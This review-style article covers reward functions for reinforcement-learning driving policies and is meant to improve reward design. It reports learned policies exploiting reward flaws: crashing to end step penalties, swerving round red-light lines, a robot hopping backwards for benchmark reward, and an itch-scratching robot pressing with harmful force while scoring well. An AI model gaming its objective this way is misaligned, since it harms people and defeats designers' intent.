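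Breaking the law can lead to fines or time in court or prison, and these have no obvious common unit. Comfort is no easier to measure. Late braking can frighten a passenger even if the car was never in danger, so counting collisions misses it. Passengers could rate each trip, but such ratings are biased, and whether a passenger uses the service again might be better evidence.

Money is one possible common unit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that government agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death against other costs. If a 10 km trip is worth a total of $10 to everyone involved, one death cancels out the benefit of 1.16 million trips. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy with rewards measured in money.

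Official statistics cover much less. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver prevents collisions but lowers this figure. The common practice is to pick fixed reward weights by hand, though some researchers randomise the weights in simulation and others learn a reward from people's judgements of drives.

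### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, which a designer can apply without training anything or after looking at a trained policy. Failing any of the first four in the table means the reward function has a flaw, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Problem to look for | What Knox and colleagues found or give as an example |
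|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 publications reward a style of driving as well as its results |
| Wrong order of preference | 7 of 9 reward functions rank a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | None of the 9 requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes a policy can learn | A racing program kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line |
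| Missing outcomes | A reward for progress that ignores comfort may produce jerky driving |
| Outcomes counted twice | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 publications whose authors described their design process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers omitted part of the reward, the time step, the discounting or the rules for ending a drive |

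*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that some of these checks are impractical to do by hand, because nobody can go through every traffic situation to see whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in it. The review calls for automatic validation, perhaps starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios. The objection applies well to checking for loopholes, but much less to the checks on preferences and risk, which need only a few lines of arithmetic.

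### Rewards for a style of driving

Knox and colleagues found several kinds of shaping, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles and keeping the steering straight. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is easy to think of situations where it is wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

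Legitimate goals can also conflict. For example, a car that saves fuel may hesitate to accelerate out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify shaping, because fuel has a real cost, so weighing it correctly against other outcomes makes the drive better overall. Steering straight has no value of its own, so a policy that sacrifices safety to collect more reward for it makes the drive worse.

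Eight of the 13 publications with shaping were examined in detail, and none described which part of the reward was the actual objective and which part was there to help learning. When a policy trained on a reward that mixes the two crashes, a reader can't easily tell whether it failed to maximize the reward or crashed because it did maximize it.

These terms remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. By its lists, about 70 papers penalise collisions and about 60 reward a suitable speed. While 38 penalise distance from the lane centre or planned path, only 26 reward reaching the destination. Seven penalise breaking traffic rules, such as by running a red light, although some others end the drive when this happens. Four penalise jerk,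 the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

To test how reward functions rank trips, Knox and colleagues calculated the return of three: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway, one in which it never moves, and one in which it reaches its destination. Anyone would rank the crash lowest, but the table shows four reward functions that do not.

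| Task | Penalty for the collision | Return if the car crashes halfway | Return if it stays parked | Return if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, from the paper that introduced CARLA | at most 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, from a system called CIRL | 100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Motorway driving | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |

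These figures depend on assumptions about speed and distance, which Knox and colleagues list, but other reasonable assumptions would not close the gaps. In the original CARLA reward, a car gains 1 point per metre, and the penalty for a total wreck is smaller than the reward for moving a tenth of a millimetre. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for every tenth of a second in the oncoming lane, so the penalty for one second in that lane is ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

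A crash also ends the drive and forfeits the points for the rest of the route. This loss is the main deterrent in all four cases, and it can teach a policy to avoid crashes when it has a safe way to continue. But it gives the policy no reason to stay parked when the only alternative is a drive that will end in a crash.

One of the seven reward functions that failed came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. All the reward functions studied in detail date from 2017 to 2020.

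### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function can rank the three trips correctly and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Call the returns for arriving, parking and crashing A, P and K, and let q be the probability that a trip ends in a crash. Driving then has an expected return of

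(1 − q) × A + q × K

Setting this equal to P and solving for q gives

q = (A − P) / (A − K)

Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10 points, parking earns 0 and a crash costs C, with no credit for the distance covered before it. Then A is 10, P is 0 and K is −C, so

q = 10 / (10 + C)

With a crash penalty C of 10, driving breaks even at one crash in every 2 trips. With a penalty of 100 it breaks even at one in 11, and with 1,000 at one in 101. A designer who will tolerate only one crash in 50,000 trips (500,000 km) needs a C of 499,990, or about 500,000. Giving the car 5 points for completing half the route before crashing would raise the required penalty by only 5.

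The penalties in the published reward functions range from almost zero to about 2,300, but comparing them directly would be misleading because a trip is worth a different number of points in each. The indifference point avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues could calculate it for two of the nine reward functions because those two rank the three trips correctly.

One reward function for training a car to cross a junction gives 1 point for getting across, and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. The total is 0.8 for getting across, −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit, and −10.1 for crashing halfway. The formula gives q = 1.8/10.9, or about one crash in six crossings. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash per 0.11 km.

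The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive that steers through crowds, has a much larger collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. At the system's average speed of about 1.4 metres per second, a collision subtracts roughly 2,300 points. A successful trip scores about 89 points more than standing still until time runs out. Driving therefore scores the same as standing still if the car crashes once in about 26 trips of 40 metres each, or once per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes about 2,000 times less often.

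The junction reward would need a penalty of about 45 million, instead of 10, to break even at one crash per 500,000 km. That figure is somewhat too high, because junctions are more dangerous than the average stretch of road and a fair standard for them would allow more crashes per kilometre, but no plausible allowance would bring it down to 10.

The indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash, because a policy that can cross the junction safely scores better by doing so, whatever the penalty. The size of the penalty matters when safety conflicts with another part of the reward. Suppose driving more aggressively earns 1 extra point per trip. With a crash penalty of 100 points, aggressive driving scores higher overall as long as it adds less than about one crash per 100 trips. With a penalty of 500,000 points, the limit is about one crash per 500,000 trips.

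### When crashing early pays

Many designers subtract a little reward at every time step so that the car does not dawdle. This can make crashing score better than driving on, because a crash usually ends the drive and stops the losses. If a car has 100 steps left and loses 1 point at each, it loses 100 points by driving on but only 50 by crashing immediately for a penalty of 50. A reward of more than 50 for reaching the destination would reverse this, but only if the car is likely enough to get there.

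The roundabout reward in the table has this fault. It subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. If the car is stuck in a queue that will not clear in the 20 seconds it has left, it loses 20 points by waiting but only about half as many by driving into the car in front. Another published reward, which Wang and colleagues used in 2020, subtracts 50 points for either a crash or running out of time. Once the car is certain to run out of time, these final penalties give it no reason to avoid a crash.

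A designer can remove this incentive by making the crash penalty larger than the total step penalties that a crash could avoid. The junction reward meets this condition, because its 20-second limit caps the step penalties at 1 point and the crash penalty is 10. LeTS-Drive also meets it, with at most 240 points of step penalties and a crash penalty of at least 500.

Other rules for ending a drive need the same check. Delavari and colleagues list 11 papers in which a drive ends if the car stays still for too long, typically to save computing time. If the car loses a point at every step, it might stop deliberately to trigger this rule. Rewarding every step without a collision creates the opposite problem, because the car may never drive to its destination so that it can keep earning points.

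Whether crashing gives the higher total reward can also depend on discounting. Most training algorithms multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, the 100 future losses of 1 point count as about 63 points, so losing 50 points by crashing is still better. With γ at 0.9, they count as only about 10, so crashing is worse.

A low discount factor can also make a distant crash count for too little. CIRL used a factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so its 100-point penalty for a crash five seconds away counts as about half a point. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox treats discounting as a separate source of misaligned rewards, alongside shaping and trial-and-error design.

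### Shaping with a guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards for guidance without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations that seem more promising. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the number of kilometres left to the destination. Driving from 10 km away to 9 km away then earns −9 − (−10) = 1 point. Driving back loses that point, so a car cannot collect reward by going round in circles. This loophole is common when designers reward progress but don't penalise moving away from the destination.

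Over a whole drive, the intermediate potentials cancel out, and the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive ends. A car that starts 10 km away therefore receives 10 extra points if it arrives. If it crashes halfway, it has gained 5 points for progress and gets another 5 at the crash, when the potential jumps from −5 to 0. A car that stays parked gets all 10 when its drive ends.

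Giving the car 5 points for a crash keeps the shaping neutral, though it looks perverse. Every drive from the same starting point receives the same total of extra rewards, so they cannot change the order of any two drives. The discounted total is also the same for every drive when γ is below 1. Without the final jump, the crashed car would keep 5 points that the parked car never gets. The published rewards above have this fault.

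The guarantee is that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It does not cover how fast a policy will learn or whether a training run of limited length will find an optimal one. Shaping also does not correct flaws in the original reward. If the original reward ranks a crash above staying parked, the shaped one will too. None of the eight publications with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely discussed this kind of guarantee.

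### Why designers keep penalties low

Designers have good reason to use shaping and small crash penalties. A reward given only on arrival is sparse, because a car that starts out steering at random will almost never reach a destination 10 km away. Delavari and colleagues list sparse rewards as a persistent problem in the field, but also warn that oversimplified rewards can trap a policy in poor behaviour.

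A realistic crash penalty also makes training harder. Suppose an untrained car crashes on half its trips. If C is 500,000, the average trip returns about −250,000 and parking returns 0, so the policy learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs. If C is 5, the average trip returns 2.5, so the car keeps driving.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a permanently low penalty. Training could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. The designer could also begin with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes once in 100 trips scores higher by driving than by parking as long as C is below 990. At one crash in 10,000 trips, that limit rises to 99,990. The penalty can approach 500,000 in stages this way without making parking the better choice. Once it reaches its final value,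 the earlier, lower penalties no longer affect which policy is best.

They proposed this schedule without testing it, and its last stages look difficult. When a car crashes once in 50,000 trips, a batch of 1,000 simulated trips has a 98 per cent chance of containing no crash. Safety would then have no effect on nearly every update, and an occasional update would include a loss of 500,000 points. Deliberately simulating dangerous situations would produce crashes more often, but the designer would have to correct for how rare those situations are on real roads.

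The designers' argument justifies training on a reward that differs from the real objective, but it doesn't explain why so few of them wrote the real objective down separately. Doing so would have let them measure what they lost by training on the easier reward.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards described much the same process. They chose a list of terms, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how this process affects a reward function. They used a task that is much simpler than driving and whose real objective is known.

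In their game, a simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes hungry again whenever it stops eating, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The real score is how many of the 200 time steps it spends not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained policies with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the real score. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical. Changing the training algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 reward functions. One of these functions led to a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and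 107 with another.

A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error partly fits it to the algorithm and settings used during tuning. If someone later uses the same reward to compare that algorithm with a new one, the comparison favours the old one.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward for the game. All but one added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the real score alone. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded another reward that did much better with a standard algorithm.

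More than half of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best a creature can do under this reward is stand at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step without risk, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible.

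Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent at some point made the mistake of judging each moment's reward separately, even though training adds the rewards up. Only 30 per cent mentioned this accumulation. The same mistake is easy to make with a driving reward that gives points for speed at every step, because a penalty of 10 looks large next to a single step's reward of 1 but is small next to the total from the hundreds of steps in a trip.

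Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer tunes only the second and judges the result by the first, so trial and error doesn't change the definition of the task. In their game, the plain score served both purposes for two of the four algorithms, for which it was the best of the 107 rewards. However, it is much easier to succeed by chance on a small grid than in a city.

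### Letting language models do the tuning

Language models can now run the same cycle of writing a reward, training a policy and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. In one round of a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight reward functions. All eight ran without errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent.

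Most of the methods performed about equally well, and only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly helped. These four were simple, such as keeping the best version of the policy from a training run instead of the last. Later rounds brought smaller improvements, probably because the models mainly adjusted the weights of terms they had already chosen, much as the human designers of driving rewards did.

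Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the trained robots. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's own reward was at fault. Two raters is a small number, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural.

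The most worrying result came from a robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the task's own reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward in the same test suite that was meant to reflect patients' preferences.

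## Driving learned in simulation with randomised reward weights

Tuning a driving reward by trial and error requires a new training run each time the reward weights change. A designer can instead train one policy on many sets of weights in a single run, give it the set used for each drive as an input, and choose the final weights after training.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy with randomised reward weights at Apple, using a simulator called GigaFlow. The policy learned by self-play, a method better known from board games such as Go, where a program improves by playing against itself. Copies of the policy controlled all the traffic, so the other drivers became more skilful as it did, and nobody had to script them or record human drivers.

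### How one policy learns many styles

At the start of a simulated drive, GigaFlow places up to 150 road users at random on a map. Each gets a destination, up to three waypoints and its own randomly drawn reward weights. A single policy network controls them all. Its input for each road user includes that user's reward weights and speed, the nearby road, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 others. The simulator scores each road user with that user's weights, and training updates the shared network.

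The policy takes the reward weights as an input because the same action can earn different rewards under different weights. Suppose two drivers in the same position run a red light to save time, and one loses 1 point while the other loses nothing. With the weights, the policy can learn to stop in the first case and drive on in the second, whereas without them it would have to compromise between the two. Researchers call this reward conditioning. After training, the designer enters the weights for the driving style they want, and the policy drives that way without being retrained.

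The randomised weights also make the traffic more varied. A driver cannot see the others' weights or destinations, so it has to be ready for both careful and reckless ones. GigaFlow makes the traffic harder to handle by leaving up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and making up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. Training leaves out the experience of these faulty drivers, so the policy learns to cope with them but not to imitate them.

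### GigaFlow's reward values

Most of the reward comes from a few events. In the table, w is the randomly drawn weight.

| Event | Reward | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | none (fixed) |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or cornering | −w per limit exceeded, at every time step | 0 to 0.1 |
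| Driving forwards at more than 2.5 m/s | up to 0.0025 per second | none (fixed) |

Smaller terms cover lane position, direction, reversing and time spent moving. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is between 1 and 4 points, so even the most reckless driver loses as much as it gains from a waypoint. Driving forwards earns less than a waypoint does, at most 0.9 points over the longest training drive, which lasts six minutes.

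The designers also had to adapt the simulated world to the reward. Because training discounts later rewards, a driver might earn more by running a long red light and reaching its waypoint sooner. GigaFlow limits red lights to ten seconds so that drivers with a large red-light penalty never gain by running them. In tests, the trained policy still waited at longer lights.

### Scale and test results

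The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The computing cost less than $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded about 80 per cent of the time steps, those with advantages close to zero. *DAPO* discards groups of attempts with identical scores for much the same reason. Discarding the time steps more than doubled the training speed.

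They then tested the policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GigaFlow policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on recorded driving | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Eight-second scenes based on recorded driving | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan does not penalise it at all, so leading on both suggests that the policy had not simply fitted one scoring rule. The CARLA result is a little less impressive than it looks because GigaFlow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made one from progress, collisions and departures from the road. They also reviewed all 187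 collisions in the 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that their policy could have avoided only five. They were judging their own system, but published videos of the failures.

A longer test filled the road with 50 copies of the policy, all with cautious weights. The copies averaged 3 million km between incidents, meaning a collision or a departure from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the policy, because all the other vehicles were careful copies of it and it received their positions directly from the simulator. Still, the test shows that a collision penalty equal to the reward for only a few waypoints can be enough when the policy gives up little reward by driving safely.

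### A follow-up in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce GigaFlow on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to put a policy on the road. In their version, a waypoint earns 0.25 points and a collision costs

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight drawn between 0 and 1 for each driver. At 10 metres per second, the expression in brackets equals 2.

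| C | Cost of a collision at 10 m/s | Cost in waypoints | Does the collision end the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | Yes |

If hitting another car is the only way to reach a waypoint, the driver with a C of 0.05 gains 0.15 points by doing it. The driver with a C of 0.5 loses 0.75 points and misses the rest of its route. If it crashes with six waypoints to go, it scores 2.5 points less than if it had finished the drive. GigaFlow's formula adds the penalty for speed separately, so every driver is penalised for a fast collision. In the Tartu formula, C multiplies the whole penalty, so a driver with a C near zero is penalised very little, even for a fast collision.

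These reckless drivers were involved in far more than their share of collisions. Pairs of vehicles that both had a C below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. At least one driver with a C below 0.1 was involved in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent expected by chance. The penalty for hitting the edge of the road had a similar effect at very low values, but above 0.25 it made no visible difference.

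GigaFlow's results support the same conclusion. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried 200 random sets of weights in nuPlan scenes, the six settings that best explained the differences in driving mostly concerned lane position, comfort and how closely the car had to approach its goal, and the collision weight was not among them. Once the collision penalty is large enough to matter, its exact size seems to have little effect in ordinary traffic.

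### What emerged and what broke

Sisask and colleagues trained two small networks and tested the better-behaved one in scenes they built on the Tartu map. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes, although the reward has no term for turning lanes. There were no collisions in 63 scenes where two cars would have collided if neither had slowed down. When a pedestrian was walking across a crossing, the car let them pass in 85 per cent of cases, usually by driving behind them. It stopped for only 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

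The cars avoided each other without following the rules of priority. In 59 per cent of the 63 scenes, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the line where the side-road car should yield changed the outcome in only one scene. Copies of the same policy can drive this way safely around each other, but a human driver on the side road would not expect the main-road car to give way.

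The policy also learned to run some red lights without a penalty. The simulator marks a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises any car that touches it. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and continued through the red light. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

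The reward had no term for stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from the more common yield signs. The policy therefore ignored them unless another car was coming. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent involved no vehicle that the car needed to give way to, and 14 per cent were dangerous.

The network scored between 17 and 29 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 92 to 99 for GigaFlow's policy. The network was about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. More training would probably reduce collisions, but it would be less likely to stop cars from using the loophole, since a more skilful driver can exploit it more reliably.

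### Simple and complex rewards

A designer might add more reward terms to try to prevent such problems. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, compared a simple reward with a complex one modelled on GigaFlow's. They trained each policy with fixed weights, without reward conditioning.

| What the weight applies to | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 1 |
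| Collision (plus 0.1 per m/s of speed) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Leaving the road | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | 0 | 0.05 |
| Direction relative to the lane | 0 | 0.025 |
| Extra penalty for speed against the traffic | 0 | 1.0 |
| Distance from the lane centre | 0 | 0.0038 |
| Driving forwards | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | 0 | 0.005 |
| Time spent moving | 0 | 0.000025 |

Both policies almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of themselves. The simple policy's collision rate was about ten times higher among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. That higher rate did not steadily improve with training. The complex reward produced the same pattern with a larger gap. The next table shows how the simple policy did in 1,000 recorded scenes that Distelzweig and colleagues selected for their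 difficult interactions.

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions the policy caused | Drives that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| A model trained to imitate human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Recorded human drivers, who cannot react | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The last row is a partly unfair test of the policy, because recorded drivers never brake in response to it. The other rows show that the policy learned to depend on how its own copies behave, and that the extra reward terms did not prevent this. The comparison can't show whether those terms made the dependence worse, because the complex reward also had a collision weight six times as large.

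GigaFlow's comfort penalty also had a different effect when the researchers reused its weight. GigaFlow applies the penalty once per time step, and its training steps last 0.3 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the same weight produces three times the penalty per second, so exceeding one comfort limit for two seconds cancels out the whole reward for reaching the goal.

Distelzweig and colleagues consider reward conditioning effective at making a policy less dependent on its own copies, but note that GigaFlow needed an enormous amount of driving to achieve this. They also trained a conditioned policy and gave it three sets of weights. The aggressive version, with a collision weight of 0.2, crashed most often. The normal and cautious versions both had a collision weight of 3.0, but the cautious one also had a stronger comfort penalty and a lower speed limit for reaching its goal. The cautious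 version crashed slightly more often than the normal one, probably because it hesitated in dense traffic, so weights that sound safer still need testing.

### Adding and multiplying terms

All these training rewards add their terms together, so enough of one can make up for a lack of another. To grade the finished policies, Distelzweig and colleagues multiply the most important outcomes instead:

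score = N × D × G × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring)

N is 1 if the car caused no collision, D is 1 if it stayed on the road, and G is 1 if it reached its goal; each is otherwise 0. A drive with 0.9 for comfort, 0.8 for alignment with the lane and 0.7 for centring scores 0.79, but a collision reduces this to 0. If the designer instead subtracted 0.5 for a collision, the drive would score 0.29, more than a safe but clumsy drive that scored 0.2 in each category.

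With multiplication, the designer does not have to decide how much comfort would offset a collision, but some useful distinctions are lost, because a gentle scrape, a high-speed crash and a car that never leaves its parking space all score 0. The product would also be a sparse training reward, since a policy that failed every drive early in training would always score 0.

The predictive driver model score (PDMS), a widely used measure for planned drives, partly avoids this. It is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area, but progress only counts as part of a weighted average with comfort and the time left before a possible collision. A stationary car gets no credit for progress but keeps some for the other two, so it outscores a car that crashes. *CaRL* distinguishes between more drives because it multiplies the reward by penalties for lesser infractions.

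How much the exact weights matter also depends on what the reward is used for. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that scores a fixed set of possible paths by adding up penalties for collisions and near misses and weighted rewards for progress and comfort. Removing terms affected its performance more than changing the weights, which made little difference. This makes sense, because a small change in the weights will often leave the same path with the best score. The result may not apply to reinforcement learning, where training can produce entirely new behaviour that a badly chosen weight happens to favour.

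### What replaces the human labels

GigaFlow used no preference labels, ratings or recorded human driving. A person would need 9,500 years to watch and rate all its training drives at normal speed. Much of the human work went into the simulator instead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained many policies, watched videos of their failures and separated bad driving from programming errors. For example, the map files contained gaps between lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, and the simulator penalised cars that crossed one for leaving the road. As the policies improved, such errors caused a growing share of the remaining penalties, much as faulty answer checkers matter more for stronger mathematics models.

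The designer also has to choose the range of each weight before training, since the policy only learns styles within those ranges. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that this replaces one search with another. No choice of weights can make up for a missing term, such as the one for stop signs in Tartu. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded properly, so they suggest learning this from human drivers.

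Other researchers already add some human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, argue that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are alien to people, and use a small amount of human driving data to prevent this. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for driving in ways that a large model of human traffic considers likely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues propose adjusting the reward weights after training until the policy drives as much like a good recorded driver as possible, which would require fitting about a dozen numbers instead of training a reward model.

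The simulator also limits what the policy can learn. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GigaFlow uses only synthetic maps and the same equations of motion for all road users, so its pedestrians move like very small cars. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving and rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that work from images instead of exact positions.

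Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, train a driving policy from recorded drives without using a simulator. A recording shows how other drivers responded to what the car did, but not how they would have responded to a different manoeuvre. Suppose the recorded car waited while a lorry passed. Pulling out may be common in the data, but pulling out in front of this lorry would not fit the lorry's recorded path. Their method estimates how well each proposed manoeuvre fits the recorded traffic and discourages those that fit badly, even if their expected reward is high. They tested it in simulation and on a real truck. The method avoids the cost of building a realistic simulator for training, but someone has to record the drives, and the designer still has to write the reward.

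## Human ratings and takeovers as rewards for driving

When designers cannot write a rule for something, such as yielding properly, people can judge the driving instead, by rating possible manoeuvres or by taking the wheel when they dislike what the car is doing.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, released a set of ratings in 2025. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because they show rare situations, such as a flock of birds in the road or a cyclist losing control.

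### How the raters score a trajectory

A rater watches the segment and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the cameras show the problem the car has to respond to. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories the car could follow over the next five seconds. Software sorts these by speed, acceleration and lane changes and usually keeps fewer than 12, and the rater selects three of them. At least one must be a good response, and the other two should be different and possibly worse. The rater sees each trajectory plotted against what the other road users actually did next.

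Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, such as a collision or near miss | 2 |
| Breaks a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacts too late | 2 |
| Brakes unnecessarily, suddenly or too cautiously | 1 |
| Makes inefficient progress, such as by hesitating | 1 |

Raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults at once. Without such extra deductions, a trajectory with all five faults scores 2.

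These deductions determine how much each fault counts relative to the others, as the weights in a hand-written reward do. One safety fault loses as many points as unnecessary braking and hesitation together. An otherwise perfect trajectory with one safety fault still scores 8, above the 6 that Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. A collision will often count as several faults, because a car that hits someone has probably also reacted late and broken the law. Together these faults would bring the score down to 4.

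### From three ratings to a score for any trajectory

A policy in training will rarely match any of the three rated trajectories exactly. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore compares the policy's positions after three and five seconds with those on each rated trajectory. If they are close enough, the new trajectory receives the rated trajectory's full rating. How close they must be depends on the car's initial speed.

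| Initial speed | Tolerance after 3 seconds | Tolerance after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 5 km/h | 0.5 m sideways, 2 m lengthways | 0.9 m sideways, 3.6 m lengthways |
| About 40 km/h or more | 1 m sideways, 4 m lengthways | 1.8 m sideways, 7.2 m lengthways |

Between these speeds the tolerance grows steadily. To score a position outside it, divide the sideways and lengthways errors by their tolerances and call the larger result d. The score is then

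rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

The formula takes the highest score from the three rated trajectories at each of the two times, averages the two scores, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

Suppose a car starts at 50 km/h and the nearest rated trajectory has a rating of 9. After three seconds the car is 3 metres further along than that trajectory, which is within the tolerance, so it scores 9. After five seconds it is 9 metres further along, so d is 9/7.2, or 1.25, and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.1. The average of the two scores is about 7.0.

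The score falls quickly outside the tolerance. Even when compared with a trajectory rated 10, a car gets the minimum score of 4 once its errors are about 40 per cent larger than the tolerance, which at higher speeds means 1.4 metres sideways after three seconds. A car also scores 4 if it turns right when all the rated trajectories turn left, makes a sensible manoeuvre that nobody rated, or exactly follows a trajectory the raters gave 2. If all of a policy's attempts at a scene score 4, they provide no learning signal for GRPO.

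### Why Waymo did not use distance or PDMS

Researchers often score a planned trajectory by its average distance from the recorded car's path. This assumes there was only one good response. If a scooter falls over ahead and the recorded car swerves left, a trajectory that brakes to a stop may be just as good but end many metres away.

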